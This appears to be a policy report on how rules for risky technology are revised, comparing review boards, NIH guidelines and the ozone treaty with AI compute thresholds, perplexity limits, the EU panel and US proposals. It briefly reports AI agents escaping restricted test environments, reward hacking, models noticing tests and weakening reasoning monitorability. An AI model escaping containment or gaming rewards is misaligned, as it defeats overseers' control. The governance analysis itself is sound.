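The British code and the institutional review boards both rely on a procedure. A procedure can deal with cases its writers did not foresee, because somebody looks at each new one. Boards that began by reviewing drug trials went on to review gene therapy and brain implants without a change in the law. But the quality of the answer depends on who is on the board and what they know.

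Different boards can reach different decisions about the same study. In a 2006 paper, the health researcher Lee Green and colleagues described asking 43 sites of the US veterans' health system to approve one low-risk study of how clinics treated high blood pressure. One site decided that the study needed no review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. The staff spent about 4,700 hours on the process. The 2018 revision's preference for a single board avoids this duplication, but it also means that no second board checks the decision.

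A board can also be too lenient. In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office invented a company and a surgical gel, then sent three commercial review boards a plan to test the gel on patients. Two rejected the plan and one approved it. Researchers pay commercial boards for their reviews, so a strict board risks losing customers to a lenient one. An AI developer that hires its own outside assessor creates the same problem.

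Carl Schneider, a law professor, argued in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that the whole system does more harm than good, because it delays useful research, spends too much effort on the wording of consent forms and has never been shown to prevent much injury. Its defenders can reply that the abuses behind the National Commission have become rare. Neither side can prove its case, since there is no comparable country where researchers worked without review. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that federal agencies still had no good measure of whether boards protect people. A procedure can therefore last for decades without anyone knowing how well it works, in part because each board produces records of its meetings and the forms it approved.

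Review boards also do not cover all research. In 2014 a journal published an experiment in which Facebook had altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to see whether their moods would change. Cornell University's board had decided that it did not need to review its researchers' part in the work, because Facebook had run the experiment and collected the data itself. Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule. Informed consent was still relevant, but no board was responsible for requiring it, and the same is true of most private AI research.

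### Europe's principles and the 2021 draft

The European Commission tried to go from principles to law with AI. In June 2018 it appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society. Three of the four principles in the group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) resemble Belmont's: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness. The fourth, explicability, means people should be able to find out how a system reached its result. The group turned the principles into seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability, and in 2020 published a checklist for companies to assess themselves. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that industry had too much influence and that the other members had softened his proposed "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow.

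The European Commission said it had derived the duties in its draft AI Act of April 2021 from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and so restored something like a red line. It placed heavy duties on systems intended for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. It placed few or no duties on most other systems.

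This classification depended on a system's intended use. A language model that drafts emails, writes code and answers medical questions has no single intended use, and the company that trains it may never learn what customers build with it. Under the draft, the duties would often have fallen on a firm that adapted the model, such as a small company building a hiring tool, although only the original developer could examine how the model had been trained. The drafters had some warning of this problem, because OpenAI had released GPT-3, a model of this kind, ten months earlier. National governments started adding provisions on general-purpose systems later in 2021, but the subject became urgent only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

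The final EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. It kept the classification by use, which still suits a program that only screens job applicants. The seven requirements remain in the preamble as voluntary guidance. They needed no correction when the technology changed, but they would have given a regulator little help with a general-purpose model. The use categories were specific enough to enforce, but they had a large gap for general-purpose models before the law passed.

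### Compute thresholds

EU law treats a general-purpose model as likely to pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Developers of these models have the strictest duties, which are to notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts the computing used for later stages such as reinforcement learning.

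The higher number comes from an order President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to report models that used more than 10^26 operations. No known model had used that many at the time, much as the 14-day limit was first set beyond what anyone had done. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number had already spread to state bills.

Regulators had good reasons to base duties on the amount of computation used in training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) lists them: increasingly large training runs took scarce chips and energy that governments could track, only a few companies could afford them, and researchers could roughly predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run. A developer also knows the amount of computation before the model exists, so the duties can begin before anyone uses it.

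OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pretraining computation of its predecessor, but the company soon retired it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Developers then turned to improving existing models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a faster rise in general capability to about the same time.

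Better methods also lower the computation needed for any given ability. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes about 27 months (8 × log₂10). An ability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order would have taken 10^25 by early 2026, so the unchanged threshold would correspond to a higher level of ability than it did at the signing.

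Evidence that this has happened came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released this year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some of them far fewer. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish said that a cutoff at 10^26 alone would miss capable models. Kaplan went further the same day, predicting that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article. Computing would still matter a great deal, but much of it would go into experiments and synthetic data.

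A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that because the statement says "most," it is consistent with Anthropic's very largest models being over the line. If so, the threshold still catches the strongest models but misses those just behind them. The thread's author worried more about international agreements, many of which would have inspectors monitor only the big computing clusters and so miss any dangerous model trained on a modest one.

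Since June, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that this would burden smaller developers and favour the best-funded laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* quotes him as putting leading models at roughly 10^27 operations. That figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, and outsiders cannot check either because developers usually keep these amounts secret. Sacks has a point about cost, though California also counts revenue, which spares smaller companies its heaviest duties. On the eight-month estimate, a tenfold cut would offset only about 27 months of better methods, so legislators who lowered the threshold once would soon have to lower it again.

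The 14-day limit and the compute threshold both looked safe before anyone had reached them. The 14-day limit is tied to a stage of development that scientists cannot speed up, but the compute threshold reflects how efficiently engineers worked in a particular year, and a very large industry is trying to improve that efficiency. The threshold could therefore become outdated without developers breaking it or even trying to avoid it.

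### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring progress itself. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The argument for perplexity is that it reflects a broad range of abilities in one number, does not max out the way ordinary tests do, and can be measured before the riskier stage of reinforcement learning starts.

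On 30 November the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made it a general proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and they want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since they did name something measurable, but nobody can obey or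 break the rule until the first limit is set.

Kaplan welcomed the idea and called loss, the logarithm of perplexity, an excellent research tool, but listed three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, as the nearly equal losses of GPT-4o and o3 showed. The table adds two other OpenAI models and includes the score Anthropic gave each model on a general index of capability.

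| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss also failed to track capability across three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which all had a loss of 0.279 while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure leaves out progress after pretraining, and had asked for others alongside it. Kaplan's figures are therefore better evidence that the limit should be used with other measurements than that it is useless.

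The second, more serious objection is that once a number becomes a limit, developers have a reason to make their models look less capable on it than they are. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentions changes to the last stage of training, added training goals, and test data in an unfamiliar format, any of which could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished product. Customers do not choose products by pretraining loss, so a developer would give up almost nothing by raising it. To fake a low score on a general capability index, by contrast, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

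*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the test text. An auditor would spot that trick, but might struggle to decide whether a new way of splitting text into pieces was cheating or ordinary research. By contrast, an embryologist has no comparable way to make a 20-day embryo count as a 13-day one.

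Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers into heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores by bad means. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger pretrained models misbehaved less, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest of four recent models to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak support for the objection, as Kaplan partly concedes, because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. More pretraining could also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which people who monitor them rely on reading.

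Larsen and colleagues, who want AI development to slow down, support the proposal but worry that developers would keep discovering better methods and storing them up, so that progress would leap ahead when a limit ended or somebody broke it. They think a lasting slowdown would require more than perplexity limits, so they would also limit research on new methods and have a third party judge compliance.

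Whether such a limit would hold depends a good deal on where it is first set. Developers could easily agree on a level far beyond their present models, as scientists did with 14 days, but nobody would know for some time whether they would really stop there. A limit near the present level would take effect immediately, since OpenAI already has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732 on its own code, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The embryologists who stopped in 2016 were following a criminal law or a settled professional norm, and their colleagues could count the days. A developer will sometimes stop too. OpenAI says that in September, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

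## How rules are revised after the experts report

When better training methods make a compute threshold out of date, someone has to notice, someone has to propose a new number, and someone with the authority has to adopt it. These are usually different people, and the old number stays if any of them does nothing. Two older sets of rules, the US guidelines on genetic engineering and the international treaty on the ozone layer, have been revised this way many times. Europe and California have since written revision procedures into their AI laws, but those procedures are almost untried.

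### The NIH guidelines on genetic engineering

In 1974 a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether an altered bacterium might cause disease. NIH chartered the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October. After scientists debated the risks at a conference at Asilomar in California, NIH issued its first guidelines in June 1976. They banned six kinds of experiment, including releasing engineered organisms into the environment and cloning the genes for potent toxins. For most other experiments they set four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Congress passed no law on the subject, but institutions had to comply if they wanted NIH money for such research.

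The researchers who had to work under these rules were the ones who noticed they were too strict. In 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* could not plausibly become an epidemic germ. Government scientists also tested something close to a worst case by putting the complete DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and feeding the bacteria to mice. The mice did not catch the virus.

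To change the guidelines, NIH published a proposal and took comments, the committee debated it in public, and the NIH director decided. The first major revision took effect in January 1979, about two and a half years after the original guidelines. It exempted many experiments and lowered the containment required for others. From then on, the director had to find that each major change posed no significant risk to health or the environment. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, also enlarged the committee to 25 members and brought in more people from outside the laboratory sciences, which gave some sceptics a vote on later changes. NIH loosened the rules for most *E. coli* work again a year later. By 1982 it had lifted the remaining bans, instead requiring the committee's review and NIH's approval for those experiments. Two members, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, had wanted to make the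 guidelines voluntary, but NIH kept them compulsory after other scientists and members of the public objected.

During 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, and none passed. If one had written the 1976 rules into law, the NIH director could not have loosened them alone, and legislators would have had little reason to spend time on a fading dispute. The drawback of leaving the rules to NIH was that it also funded the research and wanted it done. The evidence supported loosening the rules, and no epidemic came out of those laboratories, but an agency with the same interest might have loosened them even if the evidence had been weaker.

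The committee then took on human gene therapy, which its founders had not been asked to deal with. It drew up a list of questions for researchers in 1985, five years before the first approved trial, and reviewed proposed trials in public. By 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, thought this duplicated the work of the FDA, which had to approve each trial, and proposed abolishing the committee. After protests NIH kept a smaller version to discuss novel trials and left approval to the FDA. In 1999 an eighteen-year-old patient, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then found that researchers running trials with the same type of virus had promptly reported to it only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. The committee had examined the Pennsylvania trial in 1995, so its approval would not have saved Gelsinger, and the failure came later, when the people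 responsible for noticing problems did not receive the reports.

In 2016, on the advice of the Institute of Medicine, NIH limited the committee's reviews to exceptional cases. It ended the reviews in 2019, when it renamed the committee and broadened its role to cover emerging biotechnology. The guidelines are still in force, and NIH amended them in 2024 to cover gene drives, engineered genes that spread quickly through a wild population.

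### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. Because its drafters knew the science was unsettled, they also required the parties to reassess the controls in 1990 and then at least every four years, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. Three panels now do this work, covering the atmosphere, environmental effects, and technology and economics.

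Any country can then propose an adjustment, which is a tighter limit or an earlier deadline for a chemical the treaty already controls. The treaty secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the parties meet. The parties try for consensus, and if that fails they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. In practice they have relied on consensus. An adjustment binds every party six months after the UN notifies them, without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

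The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted both an adjustment and an amendment at a meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustment replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and it bound all parties the following March. The amendment added other chemicals and a fund for poorer countries, but it did not come into force until August 1992, and then only for countries that had ratified it. By the end of 1992 the parties had brought the phase-out forward again, to 1996 for developed countries. Because the same governments adopted the London adjustment and amendment at the same meeting, the difference in speed is unusually good evidence that the procedure itself affects how quickly a change takes effect.

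The parties can adjust controls only on chemicals already listed, so controlling a new one requires an amendment. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling HFCs in 2009. The parties agreed on an amendment at Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. It came into force in 2019, and the United States ratified it only in 2022.

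The technology panel and its committees include engineers from companies that make and use the chemicals. The FDA studies of paid advisers give reason to worry about this, but the engineers know whether a substitute works in a real refrigerator, and the panel only advises. The parties can also check some of the facts themselves. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Data from monitoring stations showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions fell again after the finding became public and the Chinese authorities acted. Anyone with the right instruments can sample the air, but outsiders have no comparable way to measure how much computing a company used to train a model.

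The treaty also dealt with an easier problem. A handful of companies made most CFCs, they could sell the substitutes, and in 1988 the largest, DuPont, backed a phase-out. The procedure explains how governments could act quickly, but not why they wanted to.

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act has parts of both older systems: a standing panel of experts and a power to change a number without a new law. The European Commission took applications for the scientific panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, later than it had planned. Luca Bertuzzi, a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote in July 2025 that the Commission meant to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until its own enforcement powers began in August 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2025). The panel had no members for the first ten months of that period.

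The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's working rules. They bar AI providers' employees and anyone whose contract with a provider could affect their independence. Organisations that test models often do so under contract with the developers, so the AI Office has to judge which contracts are a problem. Members publish a declaration of interests, which also covers close relatives, and must update it when their circumstances change. The Commission can dismiss members who breach the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation lists no ground for dismissing someone over their opinions. These members are therefore safer from dismissal than American vaccine advisers, although their terms last only two years and the Commission decides on renewal.

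The Commission also controls much of the panel's daily work. Its AI Office and its in-house science service provide the secretariat, and it appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk. The Commission chooses who works on each task, after consulting the chair. Members can start preparing an alert without permission, but the regulation provides payment only for tasks the AI Office requested, so this work appears to be unpaid.

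A qualified alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete EU-wide risk or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. It then sends its reasons and evidence to the AI Office, which has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or require changes. The two weeks start only when the AI Office considers the alert complete, and it can ask the panel for more information. The Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. If the AI Office decides to do nothing, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to give reasons.

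To see a developer's documents, the member leading a task needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office again has two weeks to decide. It must consider whether the request is necessary and proportionate and whether it would expose trade secrets, and it must explain any refusal to the panel. To protect the companies' secrets, only the lead member and up to two colleagues may read the documents, for a limited time. This somewhat weakens the panel's judgment, because the other 57 members would have to vote on an alert without having seen all the evidence.

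The panel does not appear to have issued an alert yet. The European Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November mentions none, and says members were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The chair had briefed national governments' representatives five days earlier, and the Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) mentions no alert either. An alert could stay confidential for a time, since the regulation does not list alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish.

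The summer's incidents did lead to action, though not through an alert from the panel. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents, found what they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The panel added its questions after its 9 October meeting. No alert was needed because the Commission could act on its own initiative and the break-ins were already public knowledge. An alert would matter more for a danger that only specialists could see, such as the decline in how well people can monitor models' reasoning, which was also on the agenda at that meeting, according to the European Commission.

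Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption may cover these incidents, because the models were being tested and were not yet on the market. If they are right, the panel can do little about it. The Act lists the provisions that the Commission may change by itself, and the definition that exempts models in development is not on the list as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Parliament and the member states would have to pass a new law to close the gap. HFCs left a similar gap in the ozone treaty, because they also fell just outside the part that officials could adjust.

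### Europe's compute threshold

Article 51 of the Act, in the version at ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold when this is necessary for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does so by delegated act, a measure that it adopts under powers given to it by a law. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could supplement computation with a different measure. The ozone treaty's adjustments do not allow such additions.

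Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states. The act then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by about 23 per cent in three months and 40 per cent in six. A new threshold would therefore be somewhat out of date when it took effect, but much less so than one written into an ordinary law. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time, though acts already in force would not be affected.

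The difficulty so far has been getting the Commission to start revising the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments that September. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported, from an internal note seen by MLex, that the review was among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April the Commission still had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu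 still set the threshold at 10^25 in September.

Part of the reason may be that the threshold is wrong in two directions. As developers build bigger models, more of them cross 10^25, including some that are no longer remarkable, which is what France and Germany object to. Meanwhile, better methods let capable models stay below it. Raising the threshold would ease the first problem but worsen the second. The Act addresses the second by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, and an alert from the panel can prompt it to do so. The alerts can therefore help correct individual cases until the threshold is revised.

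That depends on the panel learning about such a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from The Future Society and other groups, signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others. The signatories point out that the Act's heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the means to check those claims, including the amount of computing used. The ozone panels could compare what countries reported with what was in the air, while the EU's experts mostly have the developers' reports to go on.

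### California's yearly review

California, by contrast, fixed a date. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions by 1 January 2027, and every year after, and to recommend any changes. These definitions determine which models and developers the law covers, and which developers count as large. The department must consider technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. The state's register of agency reports lists this duty under Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code, with no end date and with deadlines up to 2039. The register showed no report filed ahead of the first deadline.

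The department has plenty to consider for its first report, since Anthropic disclosed only four weeks before the deadline that most of its 2026 models fall below the current cutoff. Because the report is due every year, someone in the state government has to look at evidence like this even when there has been no scandal.

However, only the legislature can change the definitions. If the department recommends a lower threshold on 1 January 2027, a legislator has to put it into a bill, both chambers have to pass it by September and the governor has to sign it. An ordinary bill would then take effect on 1 January 2028, 12 months after the recommendation. At the UN panel's rates, AI task length would grow 3.3 to 8 times in that time. Legislators can make a law effective at once if two-thirds of each chamber agree, which is hard to achieve for a disputed number. They can also ignore the report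 without explaining why. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state board update the rules itself.

A yearly report that nobody has to answer can become a routine document. The Department of Technology mainly runs and oversees the state's computer systems. It has no power to demand developers' figures for this purpose, so its advice is likely to depend on published research and what companies choose to submit. Still, a legislator who wants to amend the law will have an official recommendation to cite each January, and opponents of the change will have to argue against it.

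### The biosecurity board

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on biological research that somebody could misuse. It has no regular date for reviewing the rules and no power to change them. In late 2011 the government asked it about two papers on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The board advised that the journals *Science* and *Nature* should publish the conclusions but leave out the details others would need to repeat the work.

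On 30 March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board reversed itself and voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 in favour of Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air did not die. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce that result. Both papers appeared within three months.

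The board changed its advice in little more than three months, faster than NIH first loosened its guidelines or the ozone parties made their first adjustment. But this was advice on two papers, and the journals decided what to print. The rules for future experiments belonged to other people, who rewrote them again and again:

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Told agencies to review the research they fund on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins |
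| February 2013 | Added a special funding review for some H5N1 experiments |
| October 2014 | Paused funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| December 2017 | Ended the pause and began a new review by the health department |
| May 2024 | Announced a single, broader policy, to start in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Ordered officials to replace that policy within 120 days |

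Outside events drove most of these changes. The 2014 pause followed accidents with anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials in federal laboratories. By then the board had not met for well over a year, and NIH had just dismissed eleven of its longest-serving members. The government asked the board for advice, received it in May 2016 and adopted a version of it nineteen months later. The board recommended a wider policy in early 2023, after the COVID pandemic, and the White House issued one the next year. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered it replaced within 120 days. The deadline passed in September without a new policy.

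Laboratories therefore spent thirteen years working under rules that officials might suspend or replace at any time. Some virologists think such experiments help the world prepare for a pandemic, while their critics think the experiments could start one, and no panel could have settled that disagreement by meeting more often. A regular procedure might still have limited the changes to the points in dispute, such as which viruses the review covers.

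### Why some rules adjust and others start again

The five systems divide the work differently.

| Rule | Who notices | Who decides | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | Researchers and NIH's own experiments | NIH director, after advice in public | 30 months for the first loosening, a year for the next |
| Montreal Protocol limits | Expert panels, at least every four years | All parties together | Six months' notice, then about eight months until the 1990 change was binding |
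| EU compute threshold | AI Office, scientific panel, governments | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | No deadline to begin, then three to six months |
| California's definitions | Department of Technology, every year | Legislature and governor | About a year after the report, if they act |
| US rules on risky pathogen research | Mostly the public, after accidents or disputed papers | White House and health department | Just over three years from the 2014 pause to the 2017 policy |

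A limited power to adjust the rules makes the clearest difference. NIH could move an experiment from one containment level to another, and the ozone parties could change a phase-out date, without reopening the question of whether to regulate at all. Legislators are more willing to delegate a limited power, and opponents have less to gain from fighting it. But it covers only what its drafters foresaw, as the delay over HFCs and the AI Act's research exemption both show.

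The power to revise a rule is not enough without a deadline for deciding whether to use it. The European Commission has had this power throughout the argument over the 10^25 threshold, but has left the number unchanged while pressure from governments and changes in the technology pointed in different directions. The AI Act sets no date by which it must decide. The ozone treaty's four-year review cycle would be far too slow for AI, but it put revision on the agenda whether or not anyone had an interest in raising it. California schedules reviews but does not pair them with the power to revise the rules.

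A trigger, such as an alert, suits dangers that arise between scheduled reviews. It works only if the people who can activate it receive the facts, and in Gelsinger's case they mostly had not. Without a formal trigger, officials revised the biosecurity rules in response to headlines and made the largest changes when they were under the most pressure.

None of the five systems requires anyone to adopt the experts' advice. The two that worked best didn't need that requirement, because researchers wanted NIH to loosen its rules and voters in the ozone treaty's member countries were alarmed by the ozone hole. A duty to respond to the advice matters more when nobody in power wants change. In the 1970s, Section 205 required the health secretary to publish reasons for the response. The AI Office can close an alert without giving reasons, so the scientists who raised it might have to infer its disagreement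 from its silence.

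## Designs for an AI advisory body

In autumn 2026, several people proposed new American bodies to deal with the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their tests that summer, and in September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the industry was racing towards systems that improve themselves. By early December, Congress had created none of the proposed bodies. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, hope to regulate AI quickly (Bangor Daily News, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). But McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration, so it matters whether a design needs the president's signature.

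### Proposals in Washington

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) called in October for a bipartisan commission that would first report after six months. Zoë Baird, who advised the Biden administration's commerce secretary on technology, would include leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security, former officials, independent experts, and people from public interest groups and companies, including AI developers. She would ask them what the federal government should do about AI, what capacity it lacks, and what developers and the firms that deploy their models owe the public. They would also consider how companies, agencies and allies should share information, and which international agreements, including with China, are most urgent.

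Baird's main evidence that six months is enough is a task force set up in April 2002 by the Markle Foundation, which she used to run. Within six months it had drawn up a plan for intelligence agencies to share information more freely, and agencies began to follow it. The commission on the 11 September attacks took up many of the same ideas over the next 20 months, and Congress made them law. The Markle task force, however, worked soon after an attack and dealt with agencies that the government already controlled. Baird also credits a commission of the mid-1990s with turning the intelligence agencies towards terrorism early, though the people Tama interviewed rated its influence slightly below that of the median panel.

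Baird wanted the work to start at once so the new Congress would be ready to legislate by spring. A commission that began in January would not report until July. Congress normally creates such commissions by statute, so Trump would have to sign the bill or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

A committee made up only of legislators avoids that obstacle. In November, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, where Baird is a senior fellow, proposed one to deal with automated AI research. In such research, AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The two houses can set up a joint committee by a resolution that doesn't go to the president, although opponents in the Senate could delay it by prolonging debate. Congress can also give the committee the power to subpoena developers' documents.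 No advisory panel described so far has had that power over private companies.

The weakness of a congressional committee is that its members are politicians, split evenly or almost evenly between the parties. In 2011 Congress gave a joint select committee, with six members from each party, under four months to find $1.5 trillion in savings, and promised its bill a vote without amendments. The committee gave up in November without an agreement. An AI committee would also need a source of technical facts. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, published in The American Prospect in September, Max Moran (2026) urged rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment to meet that need.

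Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has asked Senate leaders to create a Senate select committee that would begin work with the new Congress (Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The law that created the atomic committee required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a stronger right to information than any AI panel has. But the government owned nearly all of the technology in 1946. The committee also came to promote the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

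House Democrats have already run their own commission. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, launched it in December 2025 to meet throughout 2026 (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission*, 2025). One of its chairs, Ted Lieu, told the Miami Herald that it would give Jeffries a framework by the end of the year. Its advantage over independent panels is that some of its members will soon control the committees that write the bills. But it cannot offer an agreement between the parties, which Tama found to be the main source of a commission's influence.

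A separate bipartisan bill would create a commission on AI and the economy, with an interim report due within seven months (MeriTalk's *House Companion Proposal Aims to Launch Commission to Study AI* (2026)). The commission would study jobs, education and the government's use of AI.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would give experts a different job. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four other members. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they went from a discussion draft to a bill in only seven weeks.

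Under a bill summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), all frontier developers would publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and would tell a federal under secretary about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, whereas California's law caps them at $1 million per violation, however long it lasts. The under secretary would license independent verification organisations, and the biggest developers would need independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

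Auditors check whether companies follow the law, while an advisory panel should tell Congress when the law is out of date. The panel could do this far better if it could read the audits and incident reports that this bill would produce. The bill would also provide the outside checks that California's legislators dropped.

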